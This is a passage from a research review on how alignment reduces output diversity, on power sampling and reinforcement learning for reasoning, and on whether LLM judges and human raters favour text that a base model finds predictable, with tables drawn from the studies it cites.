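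The Olmo 3 study used six tasks with checkable answers to separate diversity lost through fewer errors from diversity lost among correct outputs. The split varied greatly. When the researchers compared only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% remained in mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the lost diversity there was among wrong answers. In creative writing, which has no answer key, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's diversity, but a judge model chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

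Likelihood under the base model can't distinguish nonsense from a rare good idea, because both are improbable. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the list of possible next tokens at a point in a text, ranked by probability. They tried each token in turn, let the model finish the text, and had a judge model decide whether the result was acceptable. Good continuations were scattered far down the list among bad ones. They found similar failures to separate good from bad across 14 models, and larger models were only slightly better.

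This limits how much variety one can recover by allowing less likely tokens. Any cut-off that excludes the bad ones also excludes some good ones, and the losses compound with each step. If a sampler discards 10% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, it can still produce only 12% of the good answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ranked tokens by the generating model's probabilities, which may differ from the base model's. Even so, for an aligned model's outputs to become both less likely under the base model and more usefully diverse, the unlikely tokens it adds have to be good ones.

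The base model's level of diversity is also not always the right target. Skobelev and colleagues compared the answers of four small instruction-tuned models with people's answers to three large social surveys. For three of the models, the median collision probability (the chance that two answers match) was 1.6 to 2.9 times that of the human respondents, so their answers were less varied. On programming problems, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the models close to the human level, whether they started above or below it. A model meant to reproduce a population's spread of opinion should match that population's diversity, which may be higher or lower than the base model's.

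### Recovering diversity by asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy for mode collapse that needs no retraining. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five jokes and a probability for each. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. A request for one joke therefore produces a stock joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a spread that resembles what the model learned in pretraining.

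When the researchers asked models directly for a US state, the models kept answering with a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities over ten trials, the averaged probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.10, and lowering the threshold increased diversity. The model writes these probabilities in its answer, so the method works on commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

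Verbalized sampling has the model both write several answers together and attach probabilities to them. Writing the answers together may matter a great deal for diversity, because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling consistently produced more diverse creative writing than their baselines, which included asking for a plain list.

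However, asking a model for a plain list of answers already produces a lot of diversity. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions from 18 open models. They asked for one answer at a time, for two, and for every answer the model could produce. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. The table shows average coverage when a model is picked at random for each question.

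| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers at once doubled the number of distinct answers, even though the prompt didn't mention probabilities. With the best single model for each type of request, coverage rose less, from 18.5% to 23.8%. Quality declined as the lists went on, and on a second set of questions the answers were about two-thirds shorter. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that quality falls when a prompt asks for too many answers, so they usually request only a few at a time.

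Newer and stronger models did not do better on this measure. When asked for all answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached about 21%, while a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reached 23.8%. The OLMo model gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 with an average quality of 3.0, while Claude gave 24.2 with an average quality of 5.0. A single coverage figure does not show that difference, much as average surprise does not show the difference between entropy and distance.

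Springer and colleagues also found that prompting alone did not fully restore diversity. Asking instruction-tuned models for several different stories in the same conversation made their output more diverse, but still less diverse than that of their base models. They therefore changed the training by attaching short descriptions of topic and content to the pretraining documents. During fine-tuning, they prevented the model from changing how it chose those descriptions. The finished model first picks a description and then writes a response to fit it. For stories, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base.

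## Does likelihood under the base model pick out correct answers?

Likelihood has its best chance of tracking quality in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run the code, so a rater's taste for familiar text doesn't affect the result. If a base model assigns higher likelihood to correct solutions than to wrong ones, favouring likely solutions should raise accuracy without further training.

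Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which draws each response y with probability proportional to p(y)^s, where p(y) is the base model's probability of y. At s = 4, the value that worked best, a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Typicality bias in raters would sharpen a model similarly, but power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities.

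### Whole responses and single tokens

Lowering the temperature to 1/s also raises probabilities to the power s, but it does so one token at a time. The results differ because a token's probability is a sum over all its possible continuations. Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token texts. The table uses s = 2 and adjusts their probabilities, because the printed ones add up to 0.9.

| Text | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling |
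|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

For the first token, the base model gives a 0.44 and b 0.56, so lowering the temperature makes b more likely and ab, the most likely text, less likely. Power sampling makes ab more likely. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that power sampling multiplies each token's low-temperature weight by a factor that depends on how likely its continuations are. Here the factor is 1 for a, which has only one continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. In a mathematical solution, power sampling therefore raises the probability of an opening that leads to one clear argument relative to an opening that leads to many half-plausible ones.

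Exact power sampling would require adding up p(y)^s over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown. They build each response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the text by one block, using the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
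3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^s × g(old)] / [p(old)^s × g(new)]), where g is the probability that the rewriting step produces that version. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then start the next block.

The g terms correct for the low temperature of the rewriting step, which already favours some versions. If the g terms were equal, the sampler would have a 1 in 16 chance of accepting a rewrite half as likely as the current text. The whole procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and uses no answer key.

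### How much accuracy it adds

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each problem and rewards the correct ones. They trained the GRPO models only on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

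| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

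For the Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming. Low temperature alone accounts for much of this, including 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. The Phi results are a weaker test, because that model had already been instruction-tuned and GRPO made its programming worse. The two Qwen models also have identical baseline scores on HumanEval and on a third test, which covers science questions. These matching scores may be a copying error.

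Results were less favourable on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied power sampling to two Qwen3 base models and a Llama model. On MATH500 it added 2 to 4 points, 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, it brought the Qwen3 models no consistent gain, and the larger one's score on the 2024 problems fell from 20.0% to 16.7%. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition, a fault also seen in GPT-2's most probable text, rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

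The gap between the two studies' MATH500 results is smaller than it looks from their headline figures. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for their baseline. Karan and Du's gains were also modest, at 3 to 8 points, when measured against a low-temperature baseline.

Training a model to favour its own likely answers is riskier than sampling them. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), this training improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. Training on a reward for correct answers was stable and gave consistently higher accuracy.

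### When the likelier answer is wrong

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies when sharpening helps. It defines a gap, δ, as the average log-likelihood of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the sharpened distribution. If P is the probability of a correct response, differentiating its log odds with respect to s gives

d/ds log(P / (1 − P)) = δ

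So a little more sharpening raises accuracy when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative.

The gap can be negative even when most responses are correct. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time, through ten equally likely solutions with a probability of 0.06 each, and gives one wrong solution 40% of the time. Squaring the probabilities cuts accuracy to 18%, and raising them to the fourth power cuts it to 0.5%. The wrong solution has the highest probability only because the model always writes it the same way, while the right answer's probability is split among ten solutions. Choosing the most common final answer would give the right one.

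Choosing the most common answer also has limits. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) sampled a base model 32 times on each of 512 problems. On 121 of them, the most common answer was wrong although the correct one also appeared, and on another 82 no sample was correct. Sharpening the distribution of answers would therefore make the model more confident in a wrong answer on about 40% of the problems. Training that rewarded agreement with the most common answer still raised single-attempt accuracy by 16.9 points, because that answer was usually right. But the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell 4.9 points below the base model's.

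Common misconceptions cause the same problem for factual questions. If a base model gives a popular myth a probability of 0.5, the truth 0.3 and another error 0.2, sharpening with s = 4 raises the myth to 0.87 and lowers the truth to 0.11. More accurate prediction of human text would not remove the error, because the model may already have learned exactly how often people write each answer.

Low perplexity is also a poor guide to which of two models is more factual. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles. They trained some versions with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. They split the articles the models wrote into claims and used another language model to check these against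 Wikipedia. On science topics, a private version often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one, but a smaller share of its claims passed the check (53.6% against 56.1%). This comparison between models doesn't test whether a base model can identify the true claims in a single model's output. In that case too, averaging over tokens could hide a single false claim, as it hid the flipped bit in the proof by Veličković and colleagues.

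### Why reinforcement learning produces likely text

The finding that a reinforcement-trained model's responses had low perplexity under its base model came from only two problems. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked perplexity on four mathematics benchmarks throughout training, with 16 responses per problem. The trained model's responses became steadily more likely under the base model as training went on. The base model's original responses, including the correct ones, also became less likely under the trained model.

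The problems on which training improved accuracy were mostly ones where the base model already gave correct solutions a high likelihood. When the base model gave them a low likelihood, training tended to make correct solutions even rarer. For AIME, this comparison used only the three most improved and three most worsened problems, but the larger benchmarks used 64 of each.

Researchers measure this narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out competition problems, where 450 training steps raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. By contrast,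 a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base at every k measured.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model learning from its own samples. A correct solution with a probability of 0.30 turns up 30 times as often as one with a probability of 0.01, so training reinforces it far more. If the only correct solution has a probability of 0.01, a group of eight samples will miss it 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers. Penalising a wrong answer doesn't necessarily help either, because most of the probability it loses can go to answers that were already likely, right or wrong.

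The Qwen2.5-Math models show how this can reduce accuracy. They reason either by writing code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and training made the models use it almost exclusively, but code had been more accurate on Minerva.

Low surprise after reinforcement learning therefore partly reflects which solutions the model found during training, and doesn't show that a particular response is correct. The narrowing is also avoidable. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most predictable attempt failed, and penalised it for forgetting its earlier behaviour, pass@256 on Minerva rose to 71.7%, above the base model's level, with pass@1 at 30.4%.

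### Correct solutions that the base model finds unlikely

If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more frequent, penalising unlikely responses would do little harm. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from a single training run of a Qwen3-14B model that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent but does not add new ones. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 64 attempts per problem.

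*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) helps explain why single runs can mislead. It studied agents that had to learn to change course after their own failures, which the base model rarely did. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success. Training strengthened the old habit when that number was below a threshold, but when it was above, the agent learned to change course and did so widely. Near the threshold, chance determined the result.

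Training for longer doesn't seem to be enough, since the 450-step run lost coverage as it went on. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changed the objective from the success rate to its logarithm. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time then gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave each model 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The base model, Qwen3-4B, solved 23, and so did a GRPO-trained version. The model trained with the new objective solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved.

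Its 15 correct solutions to those three problems had very high perplexity under the base model, while 15 wrong answers written by the base model had much lower perplexity. Choosing the more likely response on these problems would have selected a wrong answer.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, a base model tends to give its own samples high likelihood, so the difference may come from which model wrote the text rather than which answers were right. Wrong answers from the newly trained model would have been a better control. Second, the 15 successes in 12,288 attempts are close to the 12 expected from random guessing, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Models don't guess at random, and the base model produced none of these answers in the same number of attempts, but only a check of the reasoning could rule out luck. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning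 Capacity in LLMs* included such a check, and 24 of the 25 hardest elementary problems that its base model answered correctly had at least one valid solution.

A second experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues gives stronger evidence that good choices can be unlikely under the base model. They had the Qwen3-4B base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the reinforcement-trained version's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

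They then applied the same rule but inserted the base model's most likely token at each disagreement. Responses in both conditions opened with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Accuracy with the base model's tokens was only 14.7%, so at these points the more likely token was, on average, the worse choice.

Such choices would barely affect a score averaged over the whole response. If the base model gave each borrowed token a probability of 0.1, together they would contribute only 0.09 nats per token to the average surprise. A response can depend on choices that the base model would not have made and still look like ordinary base-model text.

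### What carries over to open-ended writing

Sharpening can work in mathematics because correct solutions reach the same answer, while incorrect ones often reach many different answers. Good stories have nothing comparable in common. Avoiding very unlikely text can remove slips in both mathematics and fiction, but there is no reason to expect the best of several fluent stories to be the most likely one.

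Karan and Du tested power sampling on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests such as writing film reviews and emails. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 7.1% with ordinary sampling to 8.6% with power sampling, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. For Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling, at 18.2% against 17.7%. These differences are small, the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, and an automatic judge may favour predictable text. The results suggest that mild sharpening can help with everyday requests, but they provide little evidence about fiction.

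*OPERA* (2026) trains models for open-ended writing by rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer more predictable. It measures the perplexity of the reference rather than of the model's own output. This provides a training target where no answer key exists, but the reference is only one of many good answers.

The bias towards likely solutions during training should carry over more fully to tasks outside mathematics, because it comes from the model learning from its own samples. A model that rarely writes an unusual but excellent story will rarely be rewarded for one. A checker can recognise a rare success in mathematics, but a story has to be judged by a reader or a reward model, which may undervalue it because it is unusual.

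## Can predictability be separated from quality, for people and for automatic judges?

Developers often have one language model judge another's writing, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued that model judges scale easily, can explain their verdicts and agree well with people. It also listed biases, including a preference for long answers and a possible preference for the judge's own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but the data were too limited to establish a self-preference bias.

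If judges also like predictable text, prior likelihood will look like a valid measure of quality when it isn't. Suppose that likelihood and quality are uncorrelated across a set of answers and have the same spread. If the judge's score equals quality plus half the likelihood, likelihood will have a correlation of 0.45 with the score. Anyone who checked likelihood against the judge's scores would think it measured quality fairly well.

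In the HelpSteer regressions, human raters favoured the likelier of two equally correct answers, but the likelier answer may also have been clearer.

### Do judges favour text they find predictable?

The best-known evidence that automatic judges favor their own answers comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024). The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

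To find out why judges favour their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in the two answers' perplexity under the judge, and compared how often the judge and the human raters chose the first answer in each group. Perplexity affected the choices of four of the six judges more than people's, and later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave the same result. For most judges, it made no difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. What looks like self-preference may therefore be a preference for familiar text, although the researchers couldn't compute perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference.

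Comparing judges with people is a sensible way to allow for quality, but noisy human votes can distort the comparison. Suppose the likelier answer is better in 70% of pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer will pick the likelier one 70% of the time, while people who pick the better answer 75% of the time will pick the likelier one only 60% of the time. The judge then seems more biased towards likely text than people are, even though likelihood itself influences neither. Small judges such as Vicuna-7B were probably no better than people at recognising quality, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole result.

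Questions with known answers avoid the need for human votes. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, with the two answers often written in different languages. The judges' preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Some of that correlation may come from knowledge, because a model that has learned the right answer will both give it low perplexity and choose it. The language of an answer also influenced the judges when perplexity was equal, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

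Reward models show a weaker and less consistent pattern. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how much likelier each of 4,800 responses was under one chat model than under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and reward was positive for some chat models and negative for others. In absolute value, it averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some chat models. Subtracting the panel's score removes most of what makes a text predictable to every model, so the result concerns how reward models score particular models' styles.

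None of these three studies used a base model's likelihood. They scored text with the judges themselves or with other chat models.

### Judges of stories

A preference for predictable text would probably do the most harm in fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people posted on Reddit and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and one large open model rated every story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who wrote it.

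The readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. It scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while the readers did so on only two.

Perplexity under the judge correlated negatively with all 11 of the judge's scores, even those for surprise and novelty. On six of the qualities, including creativity, the judge gave every AI story the same score, so there was no variation within the AI group for perplexity to explain. If the AI stories were also more predictable, the difference between the two groups could produce much of the correlation. The judge might have been responding to some other feature of AI writing.

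Human ratings also tended to fall as perplexity rose, here measured with the base version of Llama 3 8B. The strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers may find highly unpredictable stories disjointed. If so, the readers are responding to a real fault.

### Following judges through training

Alignment makes a model's writing more predictable, so it might also make the model reward predictable writing when it judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, published in September 2026, Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models. They used four versions of OLMo-2 (the base model, after fine-tuning on demonstrations, after DPO, and the final model) and three of Zephyr, which starts from Mistral-7B and ends with DPO.

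Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers dropped 11 empty stories and measured how unlikely the remaining 1,389 were under the other family's base model, which had no part in writing them.

| Version that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats per token | 2.105 nats per token |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
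| DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| Final | 7.7% lower | same model as DPO |

Nearly all of the drop came with fine-tuning on demonstrations, but a second measure kept changing after that. Nik Khah and Bahreini scored each story under its family's final model and subtracted the score under the family's base model. The difference fell from the base model's stories to the fine-tuned model's and again to the DPO model's, for all ten prompts in both families. Stories from later stages of training were therefore increasingly familiar to their family's final model, even when they were no more predictable to an outside model. Part of this familiarity comes from general chatbot style, because largely the same stories were familiar to the other family's final model.

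In the judging experiment, each version compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so instead of asking for a written verdict, the researchers showed two stories labelled A and B, began a sentence that would name the better one, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders, then estimated how the choice depended on the stories' difference in surprise, controlling for length.

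They also checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs. The table shows the results for two wordings of the question. It also shows how many percentage points more likely each judge was to prefer a story that was 1 nat per token more predictable.

| Judge | Pull of predictability, asked for "better" | Picked the intact story, asked for "better" | Picked the intact story, asked for "more creative" |
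|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | +5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | +4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | +6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | +6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

From the base model to the final one, OLMo-2's preference for the more predictable story grew by 1.2 percentage points per nat. The average pair differed by only 0.40 nats, so the chance of picking the more predictable story rose by about half a percentage point. For Zephyr, the estimates shifted away from predictable stories. Whichever base model scored the stories, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point on an average pair.

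The study used only ten prompts, so the true growth could be larger. The one-sided 95% upper bound was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most in predictability. The highest bound per nat was between 6 and 7 points. The preference in HelpSteer was about 14 points per nat, so the study can't rule out that training gave these judges a bias nearly half as large. This comparison is rough because it is between a judge's probabilities for stories and people's choices among general answers.

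### Growth is not the same as preference

These results measure how much training added to a judge's preference for predictable text. A judge could have that preference from the start, and its verdicts would then make prior likelihood look like a better measure of quality than it is, even if training added nothing. OLMo-2's estimates suggest a preference for predictable text at every stage, although only the base model's interval excludes zero.

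The direction of that lean is uncertain, because each pair compared stories from different stages of training. Stories from later stages were more predictable, but they may also have been better. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for the difference in stage, using only the longer stories, the lean in OLMo-2's final judge changed from +6.9 to −1.1. They therefore make no claim about whether the judges favor or penalize predictable writing, only that they didn't detect the predicted change.

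The study also tests a narrow kind of quality. Judges chose a story written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, so their choices depended little on relevance. The researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens, which left some without an ending. The judges in both families are also small, and larger ones could behave differently.

### When "creative" stops working

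Every trained judge failed when asked to pick the more creative story (last column of the table). OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's fine-tuned judge preferred the scrambled version in 87% of pairs. It was still answering the question, because "A" and "B" together received 99% of the probability it gave to the next token.

The wording of the question caused the failure. Putting the question in the models' usual chat format didn't help, but replacing "creative" with "better" did. (A coding error made the prompt read "more better", but the two fine-tuned judges also passed with the grammar corrected.) Nik Khah and Bahreini think Zephyr's fine-tuned judge treated "creative" as "unusual", and scrambled text is highly unusual.

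A study that used this judge to rate creativity might therefore find that unlikely text scores well, because the judge's ratings no longer depend on whether the text makes sense. On pairs of real stories, the trained judges' answers under "creative" did vary with the stories, but the researchers treat these answers as secondary evidence.

When asked for the more creative story, judges from both families also became more influenced by length with training, and a story's position affected the final judges more than the base ones. When asked for the better story, Zephyr's judges increasingly favoured longer stories and OLMo-2's shorter ones. Some of that may come from the 220-token limit, which left the longest stories unfinished.

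### Trying to change predictability alone

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three methods of making pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. All the stories came from Zephyr's final version, so that differences in training stage would not confuse the comparison. They let the stories finish, kept pairs of similar length, and measured surprise with OLMo-2's base model.

| Method | Less predictable by (nats per token) | Coherence of the four stories meant to be less predictable | Coherence of their partners |
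|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a response with a probability under 10% | −0.03 | not rated | not rated |
| Raise the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Select from the natural variation at temperature 1.0 | 0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking for improbable stories had no effect. The model wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, subjects to which a base model may well give high likelihood. Verbalized sampling uses a similar request to increase diversity, but stories can differ from one another while each remains easy to predict.

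Raising the temperature made stories much less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. A character then asks how the river can be missing from the map.

The third method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Choosing pairs with large gaps and measuring those gaps on the same tokens would exaggerate them, so the researchers chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half. For the quality check, they took the pair with the largest gap from each of four prompts. Two of the four less predictable stories had serious lapses in logic, such as an inherited debt that becomes a thriving business.

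The two authors rated the stories themselves, without knowing which was which. They had decided in advance that every story in the less predictable set must score at least 3 for coherence, with a median of at least 4. Neither of the two sets they rated met that standard, so they never showed these pairs to a judge.

Across the eight rated pairs, the authors judged the more predictable story better in six and more creative in also six. This is very weak evidence of a general preference, because chance alone would put the more predictable story ahead in at least six pairs 14% of the time, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme. The broken stories are more informative, since three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones.

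The sentences with errors were not especially surprising to the base model. Before scoring the sentences, the researchers marked seven that broke the logic of their stories. Only one of the seven was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story, and about two would be expected by chance. The most surprising sentences included harmless odd details, such as "a deep blue river with no name". The result is only suggestive because it comes from three stories, but it fits the earlier finding that average surprise can fail to reflect an error at a decisive point.

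### A taste for likely text or for coherent text?

As with the HelpSteer estimate, a rater who cares only about coherence will seem to like predictable text whenever it is more coherent. If quality tends to rise by c for each nat of log-likelihood, a regression of ratings on log-likelihood alone gives a slope of α + c, where α is the rater's typicality bias.

The value of c depends on the texts. It should be positive for small models at high temperatures, because their unlikely outputs include broken ones. Among carefully written human texts, it may be zero or negative. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found that, among 8,005 papers submitted to conferences, reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to those with higher perplexity. The correlations were as low as 0.03, but papers with higher perplexity were more likely to get extremely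 good ratings, and award-winning papers had higher perplexity than others. These are only associations, since papers with new ideas may have both unusual wording and better reviews.

People may also prefer predictable text because it is easier to read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) supports this with eye-movement data, in which surprisal tended to account for reading ease better than the other readability measures tested. Readers of instructions or a summary can reasonably want to save effort. A model judge doesn't save effort in the same way, so its preference for predictable text is harder to defend unless it matches what readers want.

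*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) measured surprise in the everyday sense by asking readers to rate human-written and AI-written detective stories. Ratings of surprise had almost no correlation with ratings of coherence (−0.03) or enjoyment (0.06), so a plot can surprise readers without seeming incoherent. But a twist can be written in very predictable sentences, so these ratings don't show how readers respond to improbable wording.

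### A test that could tell them apart

Nik Khah and Bahreini say that the missing ingredient is a set of less predictable stories that reliably hold together. With such stories, one could run the following test:

1. Have several readers rate the quality of texts that answer the same prompt at similar length.
2. Score every text, per token, under a base model that wrote none of them.
3. Form some pairs with equal quality and different likelihoods, and others in which the less likely text is clearly better.
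4. Have new raters and several model judges choose the better text in each pair.

Raters who respond only to quality should choose the likelier text in about half of the equal-quality pairs. A typicality bias would push that share above half. The other pairs would show whether the bias is strong enough to make a judge choose a worse text. The test would need about 240 independent equal-quality pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as large as HelpSteer's (59%), and about 780 to have the same chance of detecting a 55% preference.

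To show that two texts are equally good, a study has to rule out a meaningful difference in quality, not just fail to find one. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) did this for markers added to answers, such as appeals to authority. Human raters scored the answers, and an equivalence test ruled out a change in quality of more than 0.30 points on the rating scale for all four kinds of marker the raters assessed. A model judge lowered its scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points, so worse writing can't account for its reaction.

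Noisy ratings can also make unbiased raters appear to favour likely text. If unlikely stories are worse on average, a high rating for one is more often due to chance. When a likely and an unlikely story are matched on only a few ratings, the likely one would therefore still tend to be better. Averaging more ratings per story reduces this problem.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) built some of its tests by having Gemini 2.0 Flash change one attribute of a response and preserve the rest as far as possible. This would be harder to do for predictability, which depends on every word. For example, swapping common words for rare ones would lower a text's likelihood, but it would often spoil the style too.

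### Where good but unlikely texts might come from

Published fiction is a promising source. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the openings of human-written stories from the *New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers, then compared each writer's next sentence with the model's own. The writer's sentence typically had two to four times the surprisal of the model's, in nats per token. The ratio was about two for base models and usually higher for their aligned versions.

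Holtzman and colleagues found the opposite: GPT-2's pure samples were more surprising than human web text. Literary fiction is probably harder to predict than web pages, and a single sentence gives a model little chance to drift into nonsense.

Sui also found that more surprising passages scored slightly higher for quality, with average correlations of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. But the quality scores came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, and this test needs a measure of quality that doesn't rely on an automatic judge.

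Several public collections do have human ratings. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, brought together five of them, and four contain short stories or longer synopses:

| Collection | Texts by people | Texts by AI | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTCW | 12 *New Yorker* stories | 36 | literary experts |
| Pron vs Prompt | 60 film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 120 | literary experts |
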